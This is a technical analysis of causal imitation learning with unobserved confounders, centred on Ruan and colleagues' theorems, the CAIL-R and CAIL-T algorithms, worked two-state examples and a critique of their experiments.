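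The square bracket is an average of V minus the minimum of V, so it is never negative. Dropping it gives

V(s) − B(s,x) ≥ Σ_{x′≠x} c(s,x′) = E[Y|s] − c(s,x)

A single imposed action therefore costs at least the reward that the expert earned in that state through its other actions. Let δ be the smallest such loss when the imitator picks the best action in each state:

δ = min over s of { E[Y|s] − max_x P(x|s) · R̃(s,x) }

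With finitely many states, at least two actions and a positive distribution, δ is greater than zero.

A real imitator doesn't receive V after its first action, because it has to go on imposing actions. Two properties of the backup take care of this. It is monotone, so lower values later can't produce a higher value now. And if every later value drops by an amount d, the backup drops by exactly γd. After two imposed actions the imitator is therefore at or below V − δ − γδ, and after n of them at or below

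V − δ · (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(n−1))

As n grows, discounting reduces whatever the imitator was to receive afterwards to nothing, and what remains is its true return. Hence, for every policy and every state,

V_π(s) ≤ V(s) − δ/(1 − γ)

This proves the theorem and quantifies the shortfall. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses the same two kinds of fact about the robust Bellman operator, which takes the worst case over a set of transitions.

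The worst-case gap ν* is then at least δ/(1 − γ), while the standard program gives a gap of zero or less on the same data. A learner with recorded rewards could estimate δ before training, since δ is computed only from frequencies and averages in the demonstrations.

### How much of the gap the bound captures

The bound counts only the immediate rewards that the imitator forgoes. The full gap also includes the cost of ending up in worse states, and the same algebra gives it exactly. In M̂,

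V(s) − V_π(s) = expected discounted sum of V(S_t) − B(S_t,X_t)

where the imitator starts in s and its own policy generates the states and actions.

If all states have the same value and the same loss, nothing is lost through transitions and the best imitator's gap equals the bound. In the example of the car that can slide into a ditch, most of the loss comes through transitions. By always steering gently, the imitator loses only 0.1 in immediate reward per step on the road. But each time it imposes "gentle", it also has a 10% chance of moving from a state worth 10 to one worth 0. With γ = 0.9, each imposed action therefore loses 0.1 · (1 + 0.9 · 10) = 1. The discounted expected number of visits to the road is 5.26, so the gap is 5.26, which equals the expert's value of 10 minus the worst-case value of 4.74.

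The bound is no use in that example because the ditch gives no reward, so δ is zero. The theorem also does not cover the example, because the distribution is not strictly positive.

### A worked instance

Ruan and colleagues publish the full distribution for one of their random models. It has two states, two actions and rewards of 0 or 1, and the process starts in either state with probability 0.5. Adding up their joint probabilities gives the quantities that matter here:

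| State | Action | Propensity | c(s,x) | Chance that the expert takes the action and lands in state 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6397 | 0.2410 | 0.2182 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3603 | 0.1912 | 0.2110 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5613 | 0.2076 | 0.2052 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4387 | 0.1733 | 0.3233 |

The expert's average reward is 0.4322 in state 0 and 0.3809 in state 1. Ruan and colleagues do not give the discount factor. If γ = 0.9, the expert's two value equations give V = 4.080 in state 0 and 4.033 in state 1, so its expected return is about 4.057.

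State 1 has the lower value, so it is s*. In M̂, the imitator's best policy is to take action 0 in both states. This policy earns an average reward of 0.2410 per visit to state 0 and 0.2076 per visit to state 1. It moves to state 0 with probability 0.2182 from state 0 and 0.2052 from state 1, and otherwise moves to state 1. Its return is 2.172 starting from state 0 and 2.138 starting from state 1, or about 2.155 on average, which is nearly half below the expert's return.

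The gap, imitator minus expert, is −1.901. Ruan and colleagues report −1.9019 for their causal algorithm on this instance. The published probabilities are rounded to four decimals, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) magnifies the rounding error tenfold, which can account for the difference. The close agreement suggests that they used γ = 0.9 and evaluated the imitator in the worst-case model.

With two actions, the loss in each state is at least the smaller of the two values of c, which is 0.1912 in state 0 and 0.1733 in state 1. So δ = 0.1733, and the bound on the gap is 1.733, about nine tenths of the actual gap of 1.901. By the exact formula, about 1.775 of the actual gap comes from forgone immediate rewards and 0.126 from worse transitions. The transitions do little harm because the expert's value is almost the same in both states.

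### A thousand random models

The instance comes from an experiment in which Ruan and colleagues sampled 1,000 random models with binary states, actions and rewards. The expert saw the state and the hidden variable, while the imitators saw only the state. Every performance gap was negative, and gaps as small as 0.5 were rare.

If the experiment evaluated all the imitators in worst-case models, as the worked instance suggests, the theorem already determines the sign of each gap. The experiment is still a useful check, because a single positive gap would have revealed a mistake in the proof or the code. But even a thousand negative gaps provide little evidence that imitators fail in practice.

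The sizes of the gaps are more informative, because the theorem gives only a strict inequality. As a rough calculation, if the expert takes both actions equally often and each yields a reward half the time, both values of c are 0.25, and the imitator loses 0.25 per step, or 2.5 in total with γ = 0.9. Random models tend to have fairly balanced propensities like these. An expert that takes the same action 99% of the time in every state leaves much less reward for its other actions, so δ is close to zero and the worst-case gap may be far smaller, provided that the worst state isn't too bad. The histogram therefore describes one way of drawing models at random and doesn't predict the gap for human drivers or physicians.

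### Rewards, memory and experiments

Recording the rewards doesn't remove the obstacle, because the card model reproduces them too. Narrowing the reward family doesn't help either, because the family restricts only the nominal reward, which is the same in M̂ as in the true model. Even a family with a single member therefore doesn't rule out M̂.

The theorem covers policies that react only to the current state, but the bound δ/(1 − γ) also holds for policies that use the whole history. M̂ draws a new set of cards at every step, so past states, actions and rewards carry no information about the current card. The direct proof also never uses the assumption that the policy lacks memory, since the loss from imposing x in s is the same whatever led the imitator to choose x.

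This result depends on the hidden variable being drawn afresh at every step. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* covers the case in which the history contains all the information about the hidden variable that the expert sees. The gap between the imitator and the expert over T steps is then at most of order T²ε, where ε measures the learning error, so the gap goes to zero as ε does. For example, the recorded speeds might help predict whether a tail light is lit if it stays lit for several seconds, but they would not help if it flashed independently at every step.

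Randomising doesn't help in M̂ either. It can help in robust planning if nature's choices for the different actions in a state are linked, and *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets (2026)* points out that all optimal policies may then have to randomise. A hidden variable with a simple structure, such as a slippery road, can create such links. M̂ may then no longer be an admissible model, and the theorem would not apply, because it puts no limit on how complicated U_t can be.

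Unlike more demonstrations, trying out actions in the real environment would let an imitator learn the true R and T and rule out M̂ if it were false. If M̂ were the true environment, however, the imitator would only confirm that every policy based on the state performs worse than the expert.

Access to the expert's intended action would help in every compatible model. Bareinboim and colleagues study policies of the form π(x′|s,x), which choose an action x′ based on the state s and the action x that the original decision-maker is about to take. They prove that the best such policy has an expected return at least as high as that of the best policy based on the state alone. In their shop example, always doing the opposite of what the manager intends has an expected return of 9, compared with 8.2 for the best rule based on the stock. A policy that always takes the intended action matches the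 expert in any model, including M̂. However, this requires the expert to be present at every step, and imitation is usually meant to make the expert unnecessary.

### The conditions behind the theorem

The direct proof needs only a weaker condition than strict positivity, namely that in every state the expert earns some reward through at least two actions. Some such condition is necessary. If there is only one action, the imitator and the expert act identically and earn the same reward. If the expert always takes the same action in a state, it can earn reward there only through that action, and the imitator loses nothing by copying it.

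The size of the gap depends on how far rewards can fall. If the lowest possible reward is a rather than 0, as in the recursion of Li and colleagues, M̂ pays a when the imposed action disagrees with the card, and the cost of imposing x in s is at least

Σ_{x′≠x} P(x′|s) · [R̃(s,x′) − a]

The possible shortfall depends on how far the expert's rewards lie above the floor. For the driver who mostly brakes, always braking could fall short of the expert by as much as 0.08 per decision if the floor is 0, but only 0.01 if the learner knows that no reward is below 0.7. Without a known floor, still no policy is guaranteed to match the expert, and the shortfall has no limit because the penalty in the card model can be arbitrarily severe.

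The theorem requires only that the assumptions allow the hidden variable to affect both outcomes, not that confounding actually occurs. Even if the expert ignored the hidden variable completely, the theorem would still apply to a learner that couldn't rule confounding out.

### No guarantee is not the same as failure

Ruan and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that there is a compatible model in which no policy matches the expert. The theorem does not show that this model is the true one, or even a likely one. The abstract's statement that the learner is "generally unable to imitate expert performance" when unobserved confounders exist is therefore not a prediction about the actual environment.

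In the worked instance, again with γ = 0.9, the following returns are all consistent with the same demonstrations. In the middle column, the expert ignores the hidden variable, so T = T̃ and R = R̃. The last column is for M̂.

| | No confounding | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 4.06 | 4.06 |
| Clone of the expert | 4.06 | 2.01 |
| Always action 0 | 3.72 | 2.16 |
| Always action 1 | 4.80 | 1.79 |

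Without confounding, the clone matches the expert and always taking action 1 beats the expert by a wide margin. In the worst case, the ranking of the three policies is reversed, and all three fall well short of the expert. The policy with the best worst case is also the only one that does worse than the expert without confounding, so choosing it for robustness sacrifices performance in that setting and still doesn't guarantee matching the expert.

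An imitator can also beat an expert whose decisions are confounded, as the fixed ordering rule beats the shop manager. But a learner with only the manager's records could not guarantee even the manager's return of 1.

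## Robust imitation when only the rewards are confounded

Suppose a driver brakes gently because he knows his passenger gets carsick. The passenger's condition affects how bad a hard stop is, but not where the car ends up. A recording of speeds and distances then misrepresents the rewards but captures the transitions accurately. In a confounded Markov decision process, this happens when the part of U_t that influences the expert's action also influences the reward but is unrelated to whatever influences the next state. Then T = T̃, while R and R̃ may differ.

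This makes the worst case less severe. In the card model, the imitator can still lose its reward when the imposed action doesn't match the card, but the mismatch can no longer send it to the worst state. The imitator also knows where each action leads, and can try to use this to make up for the lost reward.

### Theorem 2

The expert's return needs no bound, since the expert collects the nominal reward in the states it visits:

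expert = Σ_{s,x} R̃(s,x) · P(x|s)ρ(s)

The imitator's return is the sum of R(s,x)π(x|s)ρ_π(s), and its occupancy satisfies

ρ_π(s) = P(S_1 = s) + γ Σ_{s′,x} T(s′,x,s)π(x|s′)ρ_π(s′)

The learner can estimate everything in this equation from the demonstrations, so it can work out where any policy would spend its time. Only R is missing. Replacing it with the lower end of its range, P(x|s)·R̃(s,x), gives

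imitator ≥ Σ_{s,x} P(x|s)R̃(s,x) · π(x|s)ρ_π(s)

The learner doesn't know R̃ either, only that it belongs to the reward family. Subtracting the two lines, taking the least favourable member of the family and then the best policy gives the program in Theorem 2 of Ruan and colleagues:

ν* = min over π, max over R̃ in the reward family, of Σ_{s,x} R̃(s,x)P(x|s) · [ρ(s) − π(x|s)ρ_π(s)]

If ν* ≤ 0, the policy that solves the program earns at least as much as the expert, whatever the true rewards are.

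In the standard program, the propensity P(x|s) multiplies only the expert's term. Here it also multiplies the imitator's term, so the imitator gets credit for an action only on the share of visits where the expert would have taken it too. A clone still moves through the states exactly as the expert does, but its worst-case gap is now the sum of R̃(s,x)P(x|s)(1 − P(x|s))ρ(s), which is positive if the expert ever earns a reward through an action it takes only some of the time.

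The bound is tight because the rewards can all be at their lower ends at once while the transitions stay as recorded, as a variant of the card model shows. Let the card for each state name only an action, drawn with the expert's propensities. For every state and action, let a separate slip list a reward and a next state, drawn independently of the cards with the frequencies in the demonstrations. The expert takes the action on the card. The next state comes from the slip for the action taken. The reward also comes from that slip if the action matches the card, and is 0 otherwise. This model generates the same demonstrations, with T = T̃ and R(s,x) = P(x|s)·R̃(s,x) for every state and action. So ν* is the true worst-case gap, and if it is positive, no policy based on the state has a guarantee.

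In their abstract, Ruan and colleagues describe policies "guaranteed to achieve expert performance". The theorem supports this only when ν* ≤ 0, and it gives no conditions under which that holds. They leave the question to their experiments, which are meant to show that such a solution exists, and one of their numerical examples does show this.

### An instance with a guarantee

The example has two states, two actions and rewards of 0 or 1, and starts in each state with probability 0.5. Summing the published joint probabilities gives the table below, where c(s,x) = P(x|s)·R̃(s,x) is again the part of the expert's average reward that comes from action x.

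| State | Action | Propensity | c(s,x) | Chance of state 0 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3806 | 0.0002 | 0.467 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6194 | 0.5002 | 0.483 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4220 | 0.0002 | 0.678 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5780 | 0.0002 | 0.514 |

Nearly all the reward comes from taking action 1 in state 0. If the learner knows the nominal reward, the program becomes ordinary planning with c(s,x) as the reward. The best policy takes action 1 in state 0 and action 0 in state 1, because action 0 is more likely to lead from state 1 back to state 0.

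With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

| Policy | Worst case | No confounding |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| Clone of the expert | 1.63 | 2.63 |
| Always action 1 | 2.50 | 4.03 |
| Action 1 in state 0, action 0 in state 1 | 2.81 | 4.54 |

The last policy beats the expert even in its worst case, so ν* is about −0.18 and imitation is guaranteed. If there were no confounding, always taking action 1 would beat the expert comfortably, but with confounding it is not guaranteed to match the expert.

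The imitator gains by spending more time in state 0. Its discounted expected number of visits there is 5.62 out of 10, compared with 5.25 for the expert. It earns slightly less reward per visit, 0.5002 against 0.5004, but the extra visits add far more reward than this difference takes away.

The comparison used in the direct proof of Theorem 1 shows how much each choice contributes. If the imitator imposes x once in state s and then receives the expert's value V, its worst-case gain over the expert is

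[c(s,x) − E[Y|s]] + γ Σ_{s′} [T̃(s,x,s′) − P(s′|s)] · V(s′)

where P(s′|s) is the chance that the expert lands in s′ by any action. The first bracket is never positive, as before. The second part is positive if x leads to better states than the expert's usual mix of actions. When the transitions are confounded as well, the worst case can always prevent this, but here the transitions are fixed.

In this example, V is 2.855 in state 0 and 2.399 in state 1. Taking action 1 in state 0 gains 0.0024 per visit, and taking action 0 in state 1 gains 0.0387. The imitator makes 5.62 visits to state 0 and 4.38 to state 1, so these gains add up to the margin of 0.18. More than nine tenths of the margin comes from state 1, where the expert takes action 1 more than half the time, although action 0 would return the expert to the reward sooner.

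The guarantee therefore depends on two features of the example. First, the expert gets almost all of its reward from one action in one state, so imposing a single action sacrifices very little reward. Second, the expert navigates badly, which leaves room for improvement. The hidden variable is of little use to the expert in state 1, where almost no reward is available.

The learner's knowledge that the transitions are unconfounded also matters. If it had to allow for confounded transitions too, the best worst-case return on the same demonstrations would be 1.59. But that knowledge isn't always enough to guarantee the expert's return. In the instance that Ruan and colleagues use for the fully confounded case, the largest value of c is 0.2410, so with γ = 0.9 no policy has a worst-case return above 2.41 even if the transitions are unconfounded, while the expert's return is 4.06.

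### Why one step is never enough

If the process ends after a single decision, the imitator cannot profit from knowing where actions lead. Both sides face the same distribution of starting states, and the worst-case gap becomes

Σ_s P(s) Σ_x c(s,x) · [1 − π(x|s)]

This is the same single-decision gap as in the fully confounded case. It is positive if the expert earns some reward through at least two actions in some state. When it is positive, as in the coin example, no policy is guaranteed to match the expert in a single decision, even though only the reward is confounded.

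In the two-state example, the expert averages 0.2504 in a single step and the best imitator is guaranteed 0.2502. The gap is so small that even a discount factor of 0.01 gives future rewards enough weight for the imitator to outperform the expert. In the fully confounded instance, where rewards are more evenly spread, the imitator loses roughly a thousand times more per step, and better navigation can't make up for it. Better navigation also can't help if actions don't affect the next state, however long the process runs.

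### The algorithm CAIL-R

With a known reward and a small number of states, a planning algorithm solves the program directly. CAIL-R is meant for learners that have neither. Ruan and colleagues derive it by allowing any real-valued reward function and subtracting the penalty used in GAIL. The inner maximum then splits into a separate one for each state and action, and a change of variables turns each of these into a classification problem. The result is

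min over π, max over D, of E_expert[log D(S,X)] + E_π[P(X|S) · log(1 − D(S,X))]

The algorithm differs from GAIL only in weighting the imitator's samples by P(X|S). This weight enters both updates in the training loop. When the algorithm adjusts the discriminator D, each expert sample has weight 1 and each imitator sample (s,x) has weight P(x|s). When it adjusts the policy, it reduces the average of P(x|s) · log(1 − D(s,x)).

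In the second update, the policy in effect receives a reward of −P(x|s) · log(1 − D(s,x)). This reward is never negative, as the bound requires, and it is large for actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The weight P(x|s) shrinks it for actions the expert rarely takes. If the expert takes an action on a tenth of its visits to a state, the reward for that action is multiplied by a tenth, and if the expert never takes it, the reward is zero.

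As described, the algorithm chooses the policy that fully minimises this average. Doing exactly that could make training unstable, because for a fixed discriminator there is an optimal policy that takes a single action in each state, and that action may change when the discriminator does. GAIL avoids this by limiting how much the policy changes in each iteration.

Like GAIL, CAIL-R has to run unfinished policies. If the transitions are unconfounded (T = T̃), the learner can run them in a simulator fitted to the demonstrations instead of on a real car. The simulator may be wrong if this assumption fails. Rollouts in the real environment can test the assumption, because the learner can compare how often an action leads to each next state there and in the demonstrations.

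A learner with real rollouts does not need the assumption that the transitions are unconfounded. The derivation of Theorem 2 uses it only to calculate ρ_π, which real rollouts measure directly, and the lower bound on R holds whether or not the transitions are confounded. However, real rollouts cannot make ν* negative, and it would be positive in the worst-case model of Theorem 1.

The demonstrations don't include the propensities P(x|s), so the learner has to estimate them. With a handful of states, it can count how often the expert takes each action in each state. With continuous states, such as speeds and distances, it has to fit a model that predicts the expert's action from the state, which amounts to running behavioural cloning first. Errors in these estimates affect the guarantee. In the two-state example, the margin is about 6.5% of the imitator's worst-case return, so overestimating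 the propensity of action 1 in state 0 by 7% inflates the estimate of that return by more than the margin.

Continuous actions are a more serious obstacle. The chance that an expert picks any one exact acceleration is zero, so the lower bound on the reward is also zero. A probability density can't replace P(x|s), because it can exceed 1 and isn't the share of visits on which the expert and the imitator agree. The theorem assumes a finite number of actions, so continuous actions have to be divided into categories, and finer categories have smaller propensities and give a weaker bound.

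### Why the two measures cannot match

Ruan and colleagues describe CAIL-R as matching the expert's occupancy measure with a weighted version of the imitator's. An exact match is impossible except in trivial cases. The expert's measure adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 for γ = 0.9. The imitator's weighted measure adds up to

Σ_s ρ_π(s) Σ_x π(x|s)P(x|s)

which multiplies the visits to each state by the probability that the imitator and the expert agree there. If the expert uses more than one action in the states the imitator visits, that total is less than 1/(1 − γ). In the two-state example no policy can bring it above 6.2, and the policy with the guarantee reaches 5.3.

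The best discriminator for a fixed policy makes the problem visible. Since ρ(s,x) = P(x|s)ρ(s), the propensities cancel, and

D(s,x) = ρ(s) / (ρ(s) + π(x|s)ρ_π(s))

D could equal one half everywhere only if π(x|s)ρ_π(s) equaled ρ(s) for every action x, which would require the imitator to take both actions on every visit to a state.

This also changes the purpose of the penalty. Ho and Ermon prove that without it, the policy obtained from inverse reinforcement learning over all reward functions matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly, and they add the penalty because exact matching works badly with limited data. In CAIL-R, the two measures always differ, so without a penalty, an unrestricted reward function could multiply the difference without limit, making the inner maximum infinite for every policy.

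So training does not show whether imitation has succeeded. In GAIL, a discriminator that can do no better than chance shows that the occupancies match. In CAIL-R, the discriminator's accuracy never drops to chance, and the objective settles at a value that includes the penalty and so differs from ν*. The algorithm returns a policy whether ν* is negative or positive.

A learner that can list its candidate reward functions can check whether its policy has the guarantee. For each candidate R̃, it averages the discounted sum of R̃(s,x) over many demonstrations and the discounted sum of P(x|s)·R̃(s,x) over many of its own rollouts. If the demonstrations' average is no higher than the rollouts' average for every candidate, the policy has the guarantee, up to sampling error. The check takes little compute compared with the training, but it isn't part of CAIL-R.

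### What the objective favours

It is still worth asking which policy the weighted objective prefers. Take the driver who brakes 90% of the time, and treat the problem as a single decision. GAIL's objective is smallest for an imitator that also brakes 90% of the time. Differentiating CAIL-R's objective shows that at its minimum

P(x) · log(1 + 1/π(x))

is the same for both actions, which happens when the imitator brakes about 99.8% of the time. The weight makes CAIL-R concentrate on the expert's most common action. That is the right direction for the worst case, in which always braking beats cloning if both actions have the same nominal reward.

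In the two-state example, this preference is less helpful. Minimising the objective exactly, again with γ = 0.9, gives a policy that takes action 1 about 69% of the time in state 0 and 63% of the time in state 1. Its worst-case return is 1.81, better than the clone's 1.63 but well below the expert's 2.63. In state 1 it favours action 1, the expert's more common choice, although action 0 leads back to the reward more often.

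The demonstrations contain only states and actions, and would be identical if the reward were in state 1, so they could not have shown where the reward was. The policy with the guarantee came from planning with a known nominal reward. The penalised objective covers a very broad set of reward functions, and broadening that set can only raise ν*.

Ruan and colleagues report that CAIL-R did best on this example, while cloning and GAIL did worse than the expert. That shortfall is consistent with a worst-case evaluation, where both methods would earn 1.63 because they aim to match the expert's action frequencies. Without confounding, they would perform as well as the expert. The ranking is also consistent with either account of CAIL-R, the planned policy at 2.81 or the exact minimum of the objective at 1.81. Any version that reliably beats the expert on this example must have had information about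 the nominal reward in addition to the demonstrations.

### The driving experiment

The larger test is a driving simulation. The state contains the speeds of the learner's car and the car in front, and the distance between them. The action is to accelerate or decelerate. The reward combines objectives such as safety, comfort and efficiency. The hidden variable, again something like a slippery road, affects the reward.

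Ruan and colleagues compare CAIL-R with behavioural cloning and GAIL. All three search the same set of policies π(x|s), so a difference in results can't come from one method having more information than the others. The comparison leaves out earlier causal methods, which rely on finding a set of observed variables that removes the confounding once the policy conditions on it. No such set exists here, because the hidden variable links the action and the reward directly at every step.

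A plot of average return over more than a thousand training epochs shows CAIL-R consistently above both baselines. The means and standard deviations come from 100 trajectories. This is evidence that the propensity weight helps in at least one confounded task larger than a two-state example. GAIL is a fair comparison because the weight is the main difference between it and CAIL-R.

The plot doesn't include the expert, however, so it shows that CAIL-R beat cloning and GAIL but not whether it matched the expert, which is what the theorem is about. Ruan and colleagues also don't report ν* for this task. The spread over trajectories shows how much individual drives vary, but gives little indication of how much the result would change if the training were repeated from a different random start.

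A slippery road is an awkward example of a setting where only the rewards are confounded. It makes a hard stop more dangerous, but it also changes how quickly the car slows down, and therefore the next speed and distance. On a real road, the transitions would be confounded too. The simulation is designed so that the hidden variable doesn't affect the transitions, so the experiment tests how the algorithm performs when its assumption holds, but not whether that assumption is realistic for driving.

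Later work by some of the same researchers doesn't fill these gaps. Tagor and colleagues (2026) list the work of Ruan and colleagues among methods suited only to short tasks with few variables, but they don't include CAIL-R in the eight algorithms they compare. The closest is Causal GAIL, an earlier method that relies on a causal diagram and uses the same adversarial training loop. Its success rate fell from 74% in a medium-sized maze to 7% in a large one. CAIL-R may well have the same trouble, since it too must reach the later parts of a task by chance before the discriminator can give it useful feedback there. In *CILBench*, a benchmark still in progress, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim also test causal versions of cloning and GAIL but not CAIL-R.

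## Robust imitation when only the transitions are confounded

In an intensive care unit, an experienced team may start a drug earlier than a junior team would, and may also steady the patient in ways that nobody writes down. If the records omit who was on duty, the drug appears to work better than it does. The rewards are not distorted if they depend only on the patient's recorded condition and the treatment. In a confounded Markov decision process, only the transitions are confounded when the part of U_t that influences the expert's action also influences the next state but is unrelated to whatever influences the reward. Then R = R̃, while T and T̃ may differ.

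The imitator now earns the same average reward as the expert for the same action in the same state, so a clone's first reward matches the expert's on average. Any shortfall comes later, from the states the clone ends up in.

### Visits the learner can't predict

The imitator's return is still the sum of R(s,x)π(x|s)ρ_π(s). When only the rewards were confounded, the learner could work out ρ_π and had to bound R. Here the learner can work out R but has to bound ρ_π, because the occupancy equation that determines ρ_π contains T, and the learner can get only T̃ from the demonstrations. Even cloning doesn't reproduce how often the expert visits each state, because a clone sometimes gives the drug on a shift when the expert would have held it back, and the records never include what follows.

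For a given policy and reward function, Ruan and colleagues bound the imitator's return from below by minimising it over every transition function T that the demonstrations allow, together with the occupancy ρ_π that T produces. They compare this to the classical linear program for planning, except that T can now vary. The problem isn't linear in T and ρ_π, because the occupancy equation multiplies them and both are unknown. It can be made linear by replacing T with a new variable f(s,x,s′), the discounted expected number of times the imitator takes action x in state s and lands in s′. For a fixed policy, the occupancy equation and the limits on T are linear in f and ρ_π, so a standard solver can find the exact worst case.

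Theorem 3 compares this worst case with the expert's return, takes the least favourable reward function and then the best policy:

ν* = min over π, max over R in the reward family, max over allowed T, of Σ_{s,x} R(s,x) · [P(x|s)ρ(s) − π(x|s)ρ_π(s;T)]

Here ρ_π(s;T) is the imitator's occupancy under transitions T. If ν* ≤ 0, the policy that solves the program earns at least as much as the expert. Like Theorem 2, this theorem doesn't establish when the condition holds, so one has to check it.

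In Theorem 2, the propensity P(x|s) scaled down the imitator's reward. Here the imitator receives the full reward, and the propensity affects only the limits on T. An action the expert rarely took earns the imitator the same reward as it earned the expert, but the imitator knows little about which state will follow.

The bound is tight. Suppose the card for each state lists an action and a next state, drawn together with the expert's frequencies. The reward comes from a separate slip for the state and action, drawn independently of the cards. If an imposed action doesn't match the card, the next state is s*, but the reward still comes from the slip. This model generates the same demonstrations and has R = R̃. If s* is the worst state for the given policy and reward, the policy could do as badly as the bound allows. So if ν* is positive, no policy based on the state has a guarantee.

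### Assigning the worst transitions

Ruan and colleagues' Algorithm 3 finds the least favourable transitions by giving the lowest-valued next state all the probability that the demonstrations do not determine. Their example has two next states, worth 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose the expert takes action A 90% of the time, and it leads to each state equally often. The better state then gets probability 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45 and the worse one gets the remaining 0.55, so the expected value of the next state is 0.45 · 0.8 + 0.55 · 0.2 = 0.47. Suppose the expert takes action B the other 10% of the time, and it always leads to the better state. The better state then gets probability 0.1 and the worse one 0.9, for an expected value of 0.26. B looks far better than A in the demonstrations, at 0.8 against 0.5, but is far worse in the worst case because the expert rarely chose it.

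For fixed state values, assigning all the leftover probability to the lowest-valued state gives the worst case, since moving any of it to a higher-valued state would raise the average. But the values depend on the transitions being chosen, so the learner has to alternate between evaluating the policy under the current transitions and reassigning the leftover probability.

### One known reward function

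If the learner knows R, this alternation becomes an exact method. The best worst-case policy satisfies

V(s) = max over x of { R(s,x) + γ · [P(x|s) Σ_{s′} T̃(s,x,s′)V(s′) + (1 − P(x|s)) · min_{s′} V(s′)] }

This is the worst-case recursion with the full reward in it, and robust value iteration solves it by applying the right-hand side repeatedly. With γ = 0.9, about 22 rounds cut the error to a tenth. Each round is easy to compute with the intervals from confounded demonstrations, because the minimisation over environments only requires finding the smallest of the current values. With general probability intervals, each round needs a small search, which *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) carries out by bisection. More generally, the minimisation may be hard, and *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) warns that a single round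 can then take too much computation to be practical.

Grand-Clément proves that a recursion of this kind gives the correct worst-case optimum for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor if and only if the transition set, after adding all mixtures of its members, is a product over states and actions. The set here is such a product, as the card model shows.

The learner can also compute the expert's return from the demonstrations, since it knows R and the rewards are unconfounded. Subtracting the best worst-case return from the expert's return gives ν* without adversarial training.

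### A two-state example

Consider a process with a good state and a bad state, each equally likely at the start. In both states, the expert takes each of two actions half the time. In the demonstrations, the next state is equally likely to be good or bad, whichever action the expert takes. Let γ = 0.9.

Suppose first that the reward depends only on the action, with 0.9 for action 1 and 0.1 for action 0. The expert averages 0.5 per step, for a total of 5. An imitator that always takes action 1 receives 0.9 per step, for a total of 9. Confounding in the transitions cannot lower this total, because the reward is the same in every state.

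Now suppose that only the state matters. The good state pays 1 and the bad state 0. The expert spends half its time in the good state and again earns 5. For the imitator, each action has propensity 0.5 and a nominal chance of 0.5 of leading to the good state, so the chance it can count on is 0.25. In the worst case, the other 0.75 goes to the bad state. The imitator's expected reward is 0.5 at the first step and 0.25 at every later step, which comes to

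0.5 + 9 · 0.25 = 2.75

Both actions have the same limits, so no policy can do better.

Most real rewards would depend on both. Put weight w on the state reward and 1 − w on the action reward. The expert earns 5 for every w, while always taking action 1 guarantees

2.75w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6.25w

This is at least 5 as long as w ≤ 0.64.

| Weight on the state | Expert | Clone, worst case | Always action 1, worst case |
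|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.88 | 5.88 |
| 0.64 | 5 | 3.56 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

At every step, action 1 yields 0.4(1 − w) more reward than the expert's average. From the second step on, the imitator may be in the good state only a quarter of the time instead of half, which would lower its reward by 0.25w per step. Over the whole process, the gain totals 4(1 − w) and the possible loss totals 2.25w, and the two are equal at w = 0.64. The guarantee therefore exists because the expert chooses the lower-reward action half the time. A clone does the same, so it has no guarantee for any w above zero.

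Confounded rewards would be worse on these demonstrations. If the transitions were known and only the rewards were confounded, the worst case would halve everything the imitator earns. Always taking action 1 would then guarantee 4.5 − 2w, which is below 5 for every w.

### Several possible rewards

In this example, one policy is best whatever the weight. If the learner knows only that w is between 0 and 0.64, always taking action 1 is still safe. If w could be as high as 1, the worst-case gap is 2.25 and there is no guarantee.

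Other reward families require a compromise. Suppose the learner knows that one action gives a reward of 0.9 and the other 0.1, but not which. The expert earns 5 either way. Always taking action 1 earns 9 in one case and 1 in the other, and every policy that takes a fixed action in each state falls short of the expert in at least one case. Taking each action half the time, as the clone does, earns 5 in both, so here the clone is guaranteed to match the expert. Grand-Clément gives a similar one-state example, in which the optimal policy has to randomise because the reward is uncertain.

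A method that handles uncertain rewards or uncertain transitions alone may not handle both together. If the transitions are fixed, the return is linear in the reward function, and Grand-Clément shows that a linear program can find the best policy for a finite list of candidate rewards. If the transitions are uncertain too, his approach uses the values of individual states and needs the uncertainty about the rewards to split state by state as well. Uncertainty about a single weight w shared by all states doesn't split this way. In Theorem 3, the expert's return also changes with R, so the reward function that makes the gap largest needn't be the one that gives the imitator the lowest return.

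With a short list of candidates, the learner can still check any policy exactly, but finding a good policy to check is difficult. To check a policy, the learner computes its worst-case return for each candidate, subtracts that from the expert's return under the same candidate, and takes the largest difference.

### The algorithm CAIL-T

CAIL-T is the version of GAIL that Ruan and colleagues propose for this setting. They allow any real-valued reward function, subtract GAIL's penalty, and arrive at

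min over π, max over D, max over allowed T, of E_expert[log D(S,X)] + E_π,T[log(1 − D(S,X))]

where the second average is over trajectories that the policy π generates under the transitions T. The training loop repeats four steps:

1. Take trajectories from the expert's demonstrations.
2. Find the worst-case transitions for the current policy and generate the imitator's trajectories under them.
3. Adjust the discriminator D so that it better separates the two sets of trajectories.
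4. Use reinforcement learning to adjust the policy so that log(1 − D) falls, again under the worst-case transitions.

Unlike CAIL-R, the algorithm puts no propensity weight on the imitator's samples. It protects against confounding only in step 2, where the imitator trains in an unfavourable simulator. This simulator is simple to build when there are few states and actions. When the policy picks action x in state s, the simulator draws the next state from the recorded transitions with probability P(x|s), and otherwise moves to the worst state. The main advantage in medicine is that the imitator never has to act in the real environment. Like CAIL-R, the algorithm has trouble with continuous actions such as doses, because any exact dose has probability zero and every action would therefore lead to the worst state.

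A learner that could safely act in the real environment would have little need for CAIL-T. Ordinary GAIL could then be trained on the imitator's true visits. Because the imitator and the expert receive the same rewards, matching the expert's occupancy measure would also match its return. If no policy could match that measure, the discriminator would continue to distinguish the imitator from the expert better than chance. In the coin example, by contrast, GAIL's training looks completely successful.

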